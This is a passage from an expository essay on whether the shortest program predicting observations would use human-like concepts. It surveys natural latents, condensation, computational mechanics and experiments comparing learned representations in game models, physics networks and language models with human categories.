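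Wentworth and Lorell work out the errors for a coin. Carol, who considers every bias equally likely, tosses the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often. She does the same with another 1,000 tosses. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because the second batch can have a different median if the coin is nearly fair. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median. By the theorem, the bias therefore determines the first median to within about 0.12 bits.

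A rough check gives a similar error. A thousand tosses determine the bias to within about 0.03, and there is a 6% chance that the bias lies within 0.03 of one half. In those cases the median is nearly as unpredictable as a fair coin toss, so its uncertainty is about one bit. The average uncertainty is therefore about 0.06 bits.

The median is not a natural latent, though, because it fails to mediate. Someone who knows only that heads came up more often can still learn from one batch whether the other is likely to have 600 heads or 900. More detailed summaries of the first batch mediate better but are less redundant:

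| Summary of the first batch | Bits in the summary | Bits of it uncertain given the second batch | Bits the batches still share given the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 1 | 0.06 | 2.9 |
| Share of heads, to the nearest tenth | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Exact number of heads | 10 | 6.1 | 0 |

An exact natural latent would have a zero in both of the last two columns. With more tosses, one can round the share of heads more finely while keeping the errors about the same size. The information the batches have in common grows by half a bit each time the number of tosses doubles, so the errors become small by comparison.

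### What the two models have to agree on

The theorem assumes that both models predict X₁ and X₂ equally well. No person could predict the flutter of leaves as well as the shortest program might, but we can choose simpler observables, such as whether the oak is upright at nine and at ten. People's mistakes are a more serious problem. People who believed in miasma expected ten guests' illnesses to be independent once the condition of the air was known. If the guests infected one another, the air does not mediate between their illnesses, and the theorem guarantees nothing about miasma.

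The models must also divide the data in the same way. If X₁ and X₂ are the frames at nine and ten o'clock, a natural latent would contain whatever persists for an hour. If they are the left and right halves of one frame, it would contain mostly the light and the weather. The theorem applies to any division, so it can't identify the one that people find useful.

The theorem doesn't separate objects either. Wentworth and Lorell explain that if part of a system's state persists while the rest soon becomes unpredictable, the persistent part is approximately a natural latent between earlier and later times. The oak's trunk fits this description because it stays in place while the leaves move, but the hedge, the path and the pond stay in place too, and the theorem treats them all as one latent. One could get a latent for the oak alone by comparing two pictures cropped to show only the oak, but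 someone would have to identify the oak before cropping them.

A natural latent also has to exist. With two observables, an exact one exists only if some feature of X₁ always equals some feature of X₂, and X₁ and X₂ are independent given that feature. In the earlier example, two cameras each get 5% of 1,000 pixels wrong. The photographs are independent given the scene, but each leaves 286 bits of uncertainty about it. If X₁ and X₂ are instead two batches of ten photographs, each batch leaves only about 0.1 bits of uncertainty, and the scene is very nearly a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend grouping observations into large batches.

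The requirement that the program's latent mediate is easier to meet. Suppose a program reads the frames in order and carries nothing past noon except its memory. Its predictions for the afternoon then depend on the morning only through that memory, so the memory mediates. Any natural latent between morning and afternoon is therefore a function of that memory, however strange the program's code is.

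### A function can be long or slow

A function can be any rule that gives one output for each input. The theorem doesn't limit the rule's length or running time, so even a program that only stores the morning's video satisfies it.

A harder case is a program that scrambles its latent. Suppose a natural latent has 20 bits, enough for about a million values, and the program replaces each value with another according to a random table. The scrambled latent mediates as well as the original and determines the original exactly. But a reader needs the table to undo the scrambling, and the table takes about 19 million bits to write down.

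A preference for short programs rules out this kind of scrambling. To draw the right frames, the program has to treat each scrambled value as the value it replaced, so it has to contain the table in some form. Deleting the scrambling and the table would make the program 19 million bits shorter. Deleting a cipher with a short key might save only 2,000 bits, but the shortest program would still not contain the cipher.

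Choosing the shortest program does not rule out scrambling that adds no length, such as recording two bits as the first bit and whether the two differ. Some scrambling makes the program shorter. If the shortest program is a simulation of the universe, its starting state, together with the laws and a date, determines where a particular oak stands, but no one could see an oak in that starting state.

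As in the example of counting people in a room, a translator can always generate a picture from the program's state and apply a person's rule to it. Since a natural latent can be read from X₁ alone, any version of X₁ that the state allows is enough. This takes little longer than running the program and then the person's rule, so a limit on the program's running time also limits the translator's. But the method works for any predictor, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a better one exists.

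### Natural latents made of programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* closes part of this gap by replacing probabilities with programs. The data are strings x₁, …, xₙ, such as descriptions of n oaks. A string Λ holds what they have in common, and a string φᵢ holds the remaining details of each one, so that a machine given Λ and φᵢ prints xᵢ. The two conditions become:

- Mediation: Λ and all the φᵢ together are almost the shortest description of the whole collection.
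- Redundancy: for each i, Λ and φᵢ are almost the shortest description of xᵢ by itself.

If Λ meets the condition for mediation to within ε bits and another string Λ′ meets the condition for redundancy to within ε′ bits, then

K(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x)),

where x is the whole collection. The translation from Λ to Λ′ is now a short program. Two strings that each meet both conditions have short translations in both directions.

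The redundancy condition is hard to meet. In the earlier example, a prototype took 50,000 bits and each oak another 2,000. Suppose 5,000 bits of the prototype describe leaves, and one of the oaks appears only in winter. The shortest description of that oak would leave out the leaves, so a description that uses the full prototype is 5,000 bits too long. The prototype is therefore not a natural latent for the collection, although a version without leaves might be.

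In the article's example, a customer at a bar points at an unfamiliar drink and asks for "one of those". The bartender has to know which other drinks count as the same kind. If the drinks can be grouped so that each group has a natural latent and different groups share no information, only one such grouping exists, so the customer and the bartender will agree. Real drinks of different kinds share a great deal, including glasses and liquid. The article argues that both people already know about glasses and liquid, so complexity should be measured given this background knowledge. It also assumes that they use the same machine and agree on what counts as one drink, which it calls its "most egregious simplification". A reviewer notes that the article gives no rigorous example of such a latent.

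The result is weaker than it looks for the shortest program. The whole program can serve as Λ, since it contains everything the oaks share, so any Λ′ that meets the redundancy condition has a short translation from the program. One such translation prints a single oak and searches for a nearly shortest description of it, which includes Λ′. The search runs every program of the right length until a particular one halts, and specifying which one takes only a few extra bits. This would take far too long to run in practice, and it would work equally well on any program that prints the oaks. The theorem also applies to a human concept only if the concept is part of an almost shortest description of each oak, which people cannot check.

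### States that every good predictor must track

Computational mechanics, which the physicists James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced in 1989, gives a guarantee that does not depend on redundancy. It treats two histories as equivalent if each possible future has the same probability after either one. Each class of equivalent histories is called a causal state.

Suppose a faulty lamp is never on two nights in a row, and after a night off it comes on half the time. For predicting the lamp, ten years of records reduce to two causal states, "on last night" and "off last night". A predictor that merged these states would give the wrong probability after at least one of them. Every optimal predictor's memory must therefore determine the causal state, and the optimal predictor with the fewest states has exactly one for each causal state. This minimal set of states is unique, apart from the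 states' names.

The lamp's causal state is not a natural latent between past and future. A night off can follow either state, so we can't always tell from tonight's lamp what happened last night. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem requires redundancy because Bob might use the future itself as his latent. Computational mechanics rules this out by considering only states that can be computed from the past.

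For the park camera, the causal state would contain all the information in past frames that helps predict later ones, including information about branches, people and the time of day. The theory does not divide this state into objects. It also allows any renaming of the states, so a scrambled causal state is as good as a clear one. A program that generates the data from random bits can sometimes use fewer hidden states than there are causal states, because its hidden state may contain information that can't be inferred from the past. The shortest program therefore need not be organised around causal states.

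*AI in a vat* (2025), by Fernando Rosas, Alexander Boyd and Manuel Baltieri, applies computational mechanics to simulated worlds for testing AI systems. It finds a trade-off between how efficient such a world model is and how easily people can interpret it.

### Condensation

None of these theorems divides a large model into pieces of the size people use. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) tries to do so by changing what the search minimises. Demski (2025) explains in *Condensation* that the shortest program could be "an incomprehensible mess", although many people imagine it as a beautiful scientific theory of the data. Condensation measures how much of the description one has to read to answer particular questions, and ignores the total length.

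Demski compares this to an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook with a tag matching any of a visitor's questions. Suppose an answer about fluids takes 100 pages and one about animal populations takes 80, and both include the same 30 pages on differential equations.

| Arrangement | Fluids only | Populations only | Both |
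|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook for everything | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| One notebook per question | 100 | 80 | 180 |
| Separate notebook for the shared pages | 100 | 80 | 150 |

Only the third arrangement is best for every visitor. A condensation is perfect if, for every set of questions, the clerk fetches no more information than the answers contain. The single notebook is as short in total as the third arrangement, so a search for the shortest description would not favor one over the other.

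*A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) gives an example with 36 points on a plane, which form four clusters in two groups. A model that predicts each point from all the earlier ones is efficient for reproducing the first few points but wasteful for reproducing only the last. A model that generates all the points from a single list of random numbers is efficient only for reproducing all of them. A model with separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the clusters' shape works well for most subsets of the points. A person would probably name these same variables.

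Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same data must correspond. A latent in one, combined with all the broader latents above it, is a function of the matching combination in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which one latent contributes to every observation. But a perfect condensation exists only if each observation determines every latent that contributes to it. The oak in winter would break this condition because it doesn't show the shape of its leaves.

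*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) relaxes the condition so that working out a latent may take several observations. Its example is a picture of a tree, with one latent for the overall shape and others for the branches. Working out the overall shape takes measurements from many parts of the tree, but it should not depend on measurements from any one branch, or the details of that branch get mixed up with the shape of the tree. This works if the tree is much larger than its branches. If there are boughs and twigs of every size in between, there may be no clear place to separate one latent from the next. Eisenstat sees reasons to think that the colours at different points of a visual scene often have no condensation of the kind his theorems need. That would include the frames of the park camera.

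His simplest example of this problem is a random walk, in which a coin toss decides whether each step goes up or down. One model might record the position halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on. Another might start with the position a third of the way through. Both are reasonable, and no variable in one is the same as a variable in the other. But you can usually work out any variable in one model, with fair confidence, from a few variables in the other. Two accurate models of the oak might be related in this way. A person's "branch" might correspond to some combination of three or four of the program's variables. A reader could learn that translation, but would not find the branch as a separate part of the program.

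Small details can also be difficult to separate. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* describes a version in which each latent is a string that a main program can look up. This version divides a picture of two red squares sensibly, into one string for "red square" and one for each particular square. It fails for a random sequence in which 70% of the bits are ones. Compressing the whole sequence takes about 0.88 bits per item, but a separate string for each item takes at least one bit. The model therefore either ignores the 70% or packs items into groups, which makes single items inefficient to look up. A possible fix is to have the main program assign probabilities to the other strings and count −log₂ of a string's probability as its length.

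Demski adds that condensation does not account for how much computation is needed, and that the rule about fetching every notebook with a matching tag is artificial. Eisenstat notes that the conditions that make his latents approximately unique have no clear relation to compression, although *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions* attempts to connect the two. Condensation may therefore be a good way to search for a readable model, but it gives little reason to expect the shortest program to be readable.

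### Yudkowsky's doubt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment, has argued that an advanced AI would not think in human concepts at all. He wrote that the contents of the language model GPT-3 were probably "incredibly alien" and would not translate well into human thinking, even if people could see past the numbers that encode them. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes from this point, and he puts the probability that Yudkowsky is basically right about it at about 10–20%.

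They differ mainly over the length of the translation. Wentworth's simplified version of the pessimistic view is that no faithful translation of human concepts would fit in the AI at all. He explains that under the actual, less extreme view, the translation would be long and people would have to get it exactly right. He expects most human concepts to have fairly short translations if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true. The 2025 theorem can't settle this, because it guarantees that a translation exists but doesn't limit its length.

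In a reply to Wentworth's article, Yudkowsky takes a milder position. He would not be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, since the concept helps predict the natural world. He expects less agreement on concepts about possible actions, and least on those that depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, an AI might have no concept of "easy to understand", because easiness is not a feature of the environment and the AI may have nothing like effort. Another commenter answers that an AI that predicts people would need variables for their values, because those values affect what people do.

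Wentworth's probability and Yudkowsky's reply concern AI systems that people might build, which would have to act as well as predict. A program that only predicts the park would have no actions or effort of its own to represent, so it would lack the concepts Yudkowsky expects to cause the most disagreement. But it would also have no limit on its running time, so it would have less need for a variable representing the oak.

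## Experiments that search for short programs or few variables

Nobody can search every program that predicts the park, but researchers have searched for compact models of video games, puzzles and filmed pendulums. Their results give some evidence about which variables a model uses when a computer builds it.

If a search finds a program that uses human concepts, a shorter program without them may still exist. Only an exhaustive search like Massalin's can rule this out, and that is feasible only for programs of a handful of instructions. Larger searches try a tiny fraction of the possible programs, and many of these searches do not minimise length. They also model small worlds, so we can't learn from them how a program would handle the many weak regularities of a forest or an encyclopaedia. If people supply a variable called "ladder" at the start, its presence in the result is not evidence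 that the search would have produced it otherwise.

### Games described as lists of objects

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, built models of two Atari games out of hundreds of small Python programs. The games were Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player climbs ladders and jumps over skulls to reach a key. Each small program covers one regularity, such as how the player's speed changes on touching a ladder. The model multiplies their predictions together:

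P(next frame) ∝ P₁(next frame)^θ₁ × P₂(next frame)^θ₂ × …

The weight θ determines how much each program counts. A program that does not apply in a situation gives every outcome the same probability, so it has no effect there. A fitting procedure chooses the weights that make the observed play most probable, with a penalty on large weights. It then deletes any program whose weight is below 0.01.

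The search starts with a lot of human input. It receives a list of the objects in each frame, with a category, a bounding box and a velocity for each, rather than pixels. A tool produces the list by reading the game's memory, and Piriyakulkij and colleagues corrected it by hand for both games. They also wrote a function that tests whether two objects touch, and ten modules that prompt the language model GPT-4o about different kinds of event. A typical module prompts GPT-4o to explain a change in English, for instance that players touching a ladder get a vertical velocity of −4, and then to turn the explanation into Python.

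The search used a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames and at most 3,000 further steps of play. The resulting model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code and predicted the next frame correctly for 31% of 1,000 random frames. WorldCoder, an earlier method that writes a single program, produced fewer than 100 lines and was right 10% of the time. Its program let the player fly and fire bullets that do not exist in the game. A planner using the longer model reached the key in five of nine attempts on the original level and four of nine on a rearranged one.

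The small programs are easy to read. One makes the player drift on a conveyor belt. Another, which has no variable for gravity, produces a jump by listing seven vertical velocities: −6, −7, −4, 0, 2, 6 and 9. Much of the model's readability comes from the object list, which already had "player", "platform" and "conveyor belt" as categories.

The model is not short, either. If each line takes 30 bits after compression, the whole program takes 120,000 bits. Listing two velocities for each of five moving objects, at four bits per velocity, takes 40 bits a frame, or 40,000 bits for the whole demonstration. On these rough figures, MDL would select the list over the program. Yet the model also worked on a rearranged level, so something besides the demonstration must have created a bias towards rules that carry over to new levels. This bias most likely came from GPT-4o, which learned from text that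 often mentions ladders and platforms. K(program | GPT-4o) may be small even though K(program) is large.

Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, removed some of this help, objecting that hand-designed modules build knowledge of the game into the search. Their system, OneLife, instead prompts a language model to propose many simple laws for each observed change. Each law has a condition and an effect, and the system combines the laws' predictions by weighted multiplication, as PoE-World does. The data come from a single run of Crafter, a game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model plays that run only to discover how the game works.

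Khan and colleagues tested the result on 23 scenarios, each about one of the game's mechanics, by checking how highly the model ranked the true next state among false ones. OneLife beat a strong baseline in 16 of them. It also learned that zombies chase the player, and it gives a probability for each place a zombie might move next. However, the researchers had rewritten Crafter so that its complete state appears as text, with entries such as the position of each zombie. OneLife was therefore given human variables and only had to find laws relating them.

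### Games seen as pixels

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar video games in which players must work out the rules and the goal. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that plays these games without a supplied list of objects. The language model Claude Opus 4.8 receives a grid of coloured cells and writes Python code that extracts objects, predicts their behaviour and the rewards, and plans actions. The code must reproduce every transition seen so far, and the system returns any failure to Claude as a counterexample. The system raised Claude's score from 1.5% to 78.4%, on a scale that compares the number of actions it takes with the number people need. It completed 20 of the 25 public games.

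OPINE-World can also detect missing variables. The games are deterministic, so if one action has different effects on the same type of object, the current description must leave out something relevant. In an example from Courtis and colleagues, pressing "right" moves the player in six cases and does nothing in four. The language model can then propose a new property, such as whether a wall blocks the way. The system accepts the property if it makes the outcomes predictable enough.

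A search for short descriptions could add this variable too. Without it, outcomes that split six to four take about 0.97 bits each to record, so a 50-bit definition would shorten the total description after about 52 moves. OPINE-World adds the variable because predictions are worse without it, and does not count the bits in the definition.

"Blocked by a wall" is a human concept, but a language model trained on human writing proposed it. The system also requires the code to describe each state as a set of objects, with fields such as type, position, colour and rotation. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that the extracted state depends on the language model's priors. People also designed the games and gave them buttons and projectiles, so a program that recovered the designers' variables would use human-like concepts even if no language model had written it.

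The paper provides more direct evidence about whether programs have separable parts. It compares several ways of organising the code, using one record of play from a single demanding game. The version that had to keep the rules for each type of object in a separate unit predicted new transitions worst, even though writing it took more text on average. The successful programs kept a separate record for each object but worked out interactions in shared code, because many effects depended on several objects at once. A reader could easily find each object in such a program but could not study its behaviour in isolation.

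The system learned with fewer actions early on when it kept English notes about its guesses and unanswered questions. This might be because English concepts suit the games, or because the language model works better with English. An experiment that uses only language models cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

### Programs learned without a language model

Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, built the Neural Theorizer (NEO), which uses no language model and no labels. It learns from pairs of observations taken before and after a hidden sequence of operations. For each pair, one network chooses a sequence of symbols from a fixed list, and another carries out an operation for each symbol. The symbols have no meaning at first, but one comes to mean "left" if the second network learns to move things left whenever that symbol appears.

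In the simplest test, an object on a 10-by-10 grid makes one to three moves, each up, down, left or right. NEO trained on a third of the possible combinations, and some of the moves never appeared on their own in training, but it still recovered all four. To check that a sequence of symbols described the movement and not just one picture, the researchers inferred the sequence from one pair of pictures and applied it to a different starting picture. This gave the right result for 93% of unseen combinations and 85% of longer sequences of up to eight moves. A network that used one symbol for each whole change scored 98% on combinations included in its training and 0% on the others.

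NEO has a rule based on minimum description length. It chooses the number of steps k that minimises

λ^k × (error after k steps).

If λ is 1.2, an extra step has to reduce the error by at least a sixth. If λ is 1, the number of steps makes no difference, and if λ is below 1, longer sequences have an advantage. Baek and colleagues compared three settings with a list of 36 symbols:

| λ | Match with the four true moves (1 is perfect) | Success on unseen combinations | Success on longer sequences |
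|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 96% | 75% |
| Default (apparently 1) | 1.00 | 98% | 93% |
| 1.2 | 0.21 | 16% | 17% |

The human-like moves appeared without a penalty on length, and adding one made most of them disappear. The rule counts the steps in each explanation but not the bits needed to define the symbols. If we ignore the edges of the grid, sequences of one to three moves have only 25 different results. With 36 symbols, the network can use one for each result and explain every result in a single step.

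Even if the description length included the definitions, the shortest description might not use the four moves. There are 84 sequences of one to three moves, so specifying one takes up to 6.4 bits, while specifying one of the 25 results takes at most 4.6. The sequence takes more bits because it records the order of the moves, which does not affect the result. Given enough data, a list of all 25 results would make the total description shorter, but it would not work for sequences of eight moves. A general programming language could replace the list with a horizontal and a vertical distance, which are also human concepts but not the ones that generated the data.

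The requirement that the state after each step correspond to a possible picture had a larger effect on whether NEO found the moves. It prevents the network from passing through states that make sense only as part of a longer sequence. Without this requirement, the match with the true moves fell to 0.002 and every other score fell to zero. As with the restricted grammars discussed earlier, the recognisable parts came mainly from a limit on what the program could do.

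In another test, NEO had to discover multiplication by 2, 3, 5 and 7 from pairs of numbers. After training on two-thirds of the combinations, it succeeded on 57% of the unseen ones, and on 96% when it could try 1,024 candidate sequences. For sequences of four to six multiplications, such as the one that turns 73 into 273,750, trying more candidates raised success from 2% to 70%. The parts a human would use are harder to replace here than most everyday categories are, because 2, 3, 5 and 7 are prime and no sequence of other whole-number multiplications is equivalent to multiplying by any of them.

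The researchers chose the operations that generated the data in these tests and in a third that used image edits such as rotation and brightening, so NEO had human-like parts to recover. Baek and colleagues warn that the symbols may not match human concepts or real causes. *BabyTheorist* (2026) is a newer benchmark for the same task.

### Counting the variables in a video

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, used videos of nine physical systems, including a flame, a lava lamp and several pendulums. Each frame contains 49,152 numbers, but the state of a simple pendulum can be described with two, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The researchers gave their networks pairs of consecutive frames, which are enough to work out speeds, but no physical measurements or chosen list of operations.

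Their method has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict the next two frames, passing all the information through a bottleneck of 64 or 8,192 numbers.
2. Estimate how many independent variables those numbers contain. If there are d, the number of recorded states within a small distance r of a given state grows as r^d. Doubling the distance then gives about 4 times as many neighbours if d is 2, and 16 times as many if d is 4.
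3. Train a second network to compress the contents of the bottleneck into d numbers.

After rounding, the estimates were 2 for a single pendulum, 4 for a double pendulum with rigid arms and 6 for an elastic double pendulum, which match standard physics. Chen and colleagues rounded to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so their analysis used a little knowledge of physics.

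Using few variables also helped with long predictions. When the researchers fed each predicted picture of a double pendulum back in as the next input, the versions with 64 or 8,192 variables soon produced blurred or empty pictures. The versions with 4 or 6 variables kept the pendulum's arms recognisable for longer, although they were less accurate over a single step.

The number of variables does not determine which variables to use. If the angle is a and its rate of change is b, in suitable units, then a + b and a − b describe the state just as completely. A model with few variables can also still have a long description, because the count of variables leaves out the many weights the networks need to turn two numbers into a picture.

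To test whether the learned variables had physical meaning, Chen and colleagues trained a five-layer network to compute familiar quantities from them, using the true values for 30% of the data. For comparison, they repeated this with the same number of variables from principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the weighted sums that vary most.

| Quantity | Error using learned variables | Error using weighted sums of the 8,192 numbers |
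|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, angle | 6° | 20° |
| Single pendulum, angular velocity | 43° per second | 135° per second |
| Double pendulum, angle of first arm | 10° | 29° |
| Double pendulum, angle of second arm | 10° | 46° |
| Double pendulum, angular velocity of second arm | 127° per second | 380° per second |

The learned variables contain much of the information about the angles and speeds, but extracting it requires training a translation. Nobody measured how short that translation could be. To train it, people must also know which quantities to measure, and for a flame they may not. Chen and colleagues leave translating unfamiliar systems' variables into human terms to future work.

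Later work adds further requirements. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) looks for variables that change smoothly as the system moves. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) looks for variables that describe the motion accurately and help people interpret it. Interpretability needs a separate requirement because many equally small sets of variables describe the same motion, and most would mean nothing to a physicist.

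### Whether separate searches agree

If many sets of variables work equally well, two searches could easily find different ones. *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (Fu, Liu and Tegmark, 2025) trained many networks on problems in classical mechanics, starting from different random settings. With more physical systems in the training data, the networks tended to converge on the same theory, although they sometimes formed groups with different theories.

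On textbook problems, the networks ended with one of two descriptions that physicists already use, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian. For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k, at position x and moving at velocity v, these are

L = ½mv² − ½kx² and H = p²/(2m) + ½kx²,

where p is the momentum, mv. The Lagrangian uses position and velocity as its basic variables, and the Hamiltonian uses position and momentum. Both give the same motion, and one can translate between them by multiplying or dividing by the mass. In this case, two accurate models have different ontologies but a very short translation connects them.

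Both descriptions fitted the textbook problems, but only the Lagrangian one generalised when Fu and colleagues extended the problems to non-standard physics.

The networks' design probably contributed to this agreement. It generalises earlier networks that physicists had built around Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, so the networks could easily express those two theories. They also shared one architecture and training method. A search over all programs would not be restricted to either, and it might find a shorter theory that these networks could not easily learn.

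## Experiments that compare learned concepts with human ones

General-purpose neural networks have been trained on photographs, text, simulated orbits and chess games. They provide a broader test of which concepts a learner acquires than networks built for mechanics do. What they learn is evidence about the shortest program only to the extent that training favours short descriptions.

### How strongly networks favour simple functions

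In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) measured this preference on functions small enough to study in detail. Each function takes seven bits and returns one, so a string of 128 bits, one for each possible input, describes it completely. There are 2^128 such functions, or about 3 × 10^38. The researchers estimated a function's complexity with a Lempel-Ziv measure, which works like a file compressor and gives low values to strings that repeat earlier patterns.

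They then set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function f fell roughly as

P(f) ≈ 2^(−C(f)),

where C(f) is its estimated complexity. This resembles the Solomonoff prior. The number of functions with complexity C grows roughly as 2^C, so the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity.

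Training on 64 of the 128 inputs leaves 2^64 functions that fit, and a random choice among them does no better than guessing on the other 64 inputs. Trained networks did much better when the true function was simple. Mingard and colleagues then weakened the networks' bias toward simple functions by starting from larger random weights. The simplest functions still had about 10^25 times the average probability, but the trained networks made many more mistakes on simple functions than before. Neither kind of network did well on very complex functions.

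*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reported the same bias in a network with two hidden layers, and signs of it in more realistic networks. The evidence for large networks is less direct. For two standard sets of small images, Mingard and colleagues had to use a different measure of complexity and could show only that the results followed a similar pattern. A Lempel-Ziv measure also misses patterns other than repetition, such as the rule that generates the digits of π. The researchers do not know how deep the resemblance to Solomonoff induction is, and they think that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 comes from other biases.

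The bias concerns only functions, meaning which output goes with which input, and this is a bigger limitation for the question of human concepts. Many different computations can implement the same function, and their intermediate steps may have nothing in common.

### Addition by waves

A well-known example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, that had learned to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours. In Python, the whole function is (a + b) % 113.

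The transformer computed it with angles. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30°, so 7 is at 210° and 8 is at 240°. Together they make 450°, which is one full turn plus 90°, the position of 3 o'clock. The transformer stored the sine and cosine of each number's angle and combined them using

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and the matching rule for sines. It then gave each possible answer a score that was highest when the answer's angle matched the sum. With 113 hours, neighbouring answers are only 3.2° apart, and the cosine of 3.2° is 0.998, so the right answer would barely beat the ones beside it. The transformer solved this by using several frequencies at once. At a higher frequency, each hour moves the angle further around the circle, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

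Mathematicians call these waves Fourier components, so a reader can learn what the network does. But people don't add this way, and the Python version is far shorter. The waves may still have been the simplest solution for a network that mostly multiplies and adds and has no instruction for taking a remainder. A network's architecture, like a programming language, affects which computations are easy to express.

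A trained network is only a rough stand-in for the shortest program. It also has limited time, so its concepts may match human ones even if those of a program without that limit do not.

### Do different networks group things alike?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that neural networks converge on the same representation of the world as they grow and improve, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes the proposed endpoint as an ideal representation that reflects the true statistical structure of the world. If there is such an endpoint, the shortest program that explains the observations might use a similar representation.

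Their main test used 1,024 pictures, each paired with a text. For each pair, they found the k other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly to the picture, and the k other texts that a language model represented most similarly to the text. The score is the share of these neighbours that belong to the same pairs in both models. More capable language models had higher scores.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) argues that this test detects only coarse agreement. If the collection has only six pictures of dogs, any two models that recognise dogs will agree on the five nearest neighbours of each one. In a collection of a million pictures with thousands of dogs, they would also have to agree on which dogs look most alike. The paper found that agreement falls sharply as the collection grows, unless the number of neighbours compared grows in proportion. It also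 found that, among recent language models, stronger ones no longer score higher. These results weaken the claim that networks converge on one detailed representation. They are weaker evidence against the idea that networks share human concepts, because "dog" is itself a coarse category.

Model size can also inflate similarity scores. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) by shuffling the items to see what scores chance would produce. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the correction removed most of the upward trend with model size in measures that compare the overall arrangement of items. Larger models still agreed more on which items were nearest neighbours, but not on how far apart items were.

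These measures do not show whether the networks share any variables. If we rotate all of a network's internal states together, every distance stays the same, but each variable becomes a mixture of the old ones.

### Which dimensions networks share

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, looked directly for variables shared by 162 vision models, using 22,248 pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they calculated how similar its internal states were for every pair of pictures, then broke these similarities into 50 dimensions. Every picture has a value of zero or more on each dimension. For example, one dimension might be high for animals and another for red things. They scored each dimension by how well it matched its counterparts in the other models, with chance agreement near 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

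Scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, compared with a ceiling of about 0.84 estimated from repeated runs of the same model. People then labelled 1,059 representative dimensions as semantic, visual, both or neither. They labelled 78% of the low-scoring dimensions "neither", meaning they could not find a clear pattern, compared with only 4% of the high-scoring ones. They labelled 80% of the high-scoring dimensions as at least partly semantic.

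This is the best evidence here that variables shared by many networks tend to be ones that people recognise. But the method required values not to be negative, which makes dimensions easier to interpret, so it helped to produce readable ones. How widely a dimension was shared also had almost no relation to how much it contributed to the model's similarities, with a typical correlation of 0.08. Someone who understood all of a network's shared dimensions might therefore still miss much of what it uses to tell pictures apart.

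Comparing a network with people shows a similar mixture. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) used 4.7 million human choices of the odd one out among three objects. They generated 20 million such choices from VGG-16, an image classifier, by pairing the two pictures that produced the most similar internal states in the network and counting the third as the odd one out. They then found the dimensions that best predicted each set of choices, 68 for people and 70 for the network.

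Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network relied much more on visual properties such as being round, green or stringy. Four other networks had the same visual bias. The two studies are compatible because a network can share some semantic dimensions with many other networks and still depend heavily on texture and colour.

### Categories in language models

People's categories may differ from a network's because people compress less. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, tested this with 1,049 items from classic psychology experiments, in 34 categories such as furniture and birds. They took the vectors that represent the items in more than 40 language models and grouped them with k-means, a procedure designed to keep each vector close to the centre of its group.

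The groups resembled human categories. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models 100 times its size. The models did worse at judging how typical an item is. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so one might expect the vector for "robin" to be closer to the vector for "bird". For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's ratings was below 0.2, though the distance between two vectors may be a poor measure of what a model has learned.

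To compare compression, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a score,

L = I(X;C) + average squared distance from an item to the centre of its group,

where I(X;C) is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For 1,024 items in 32 equal groups, this is 5 bits, half of the 10 needed to identify an item. A lower L means a better trade-off between few bits and tight groups. The groups from every model scored lower than the human categories, and Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively, while people keep details that help them reason flexibly.

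The design of the comparison makes this result hard to interpret. The distances come from the model's vectors, and k-means chooses groups to make those distances small, while people did not choose their categories to fit a language model's vectors. K-means would still beat the human categories if we replaced the vectors with random ones, which contain no concepts.

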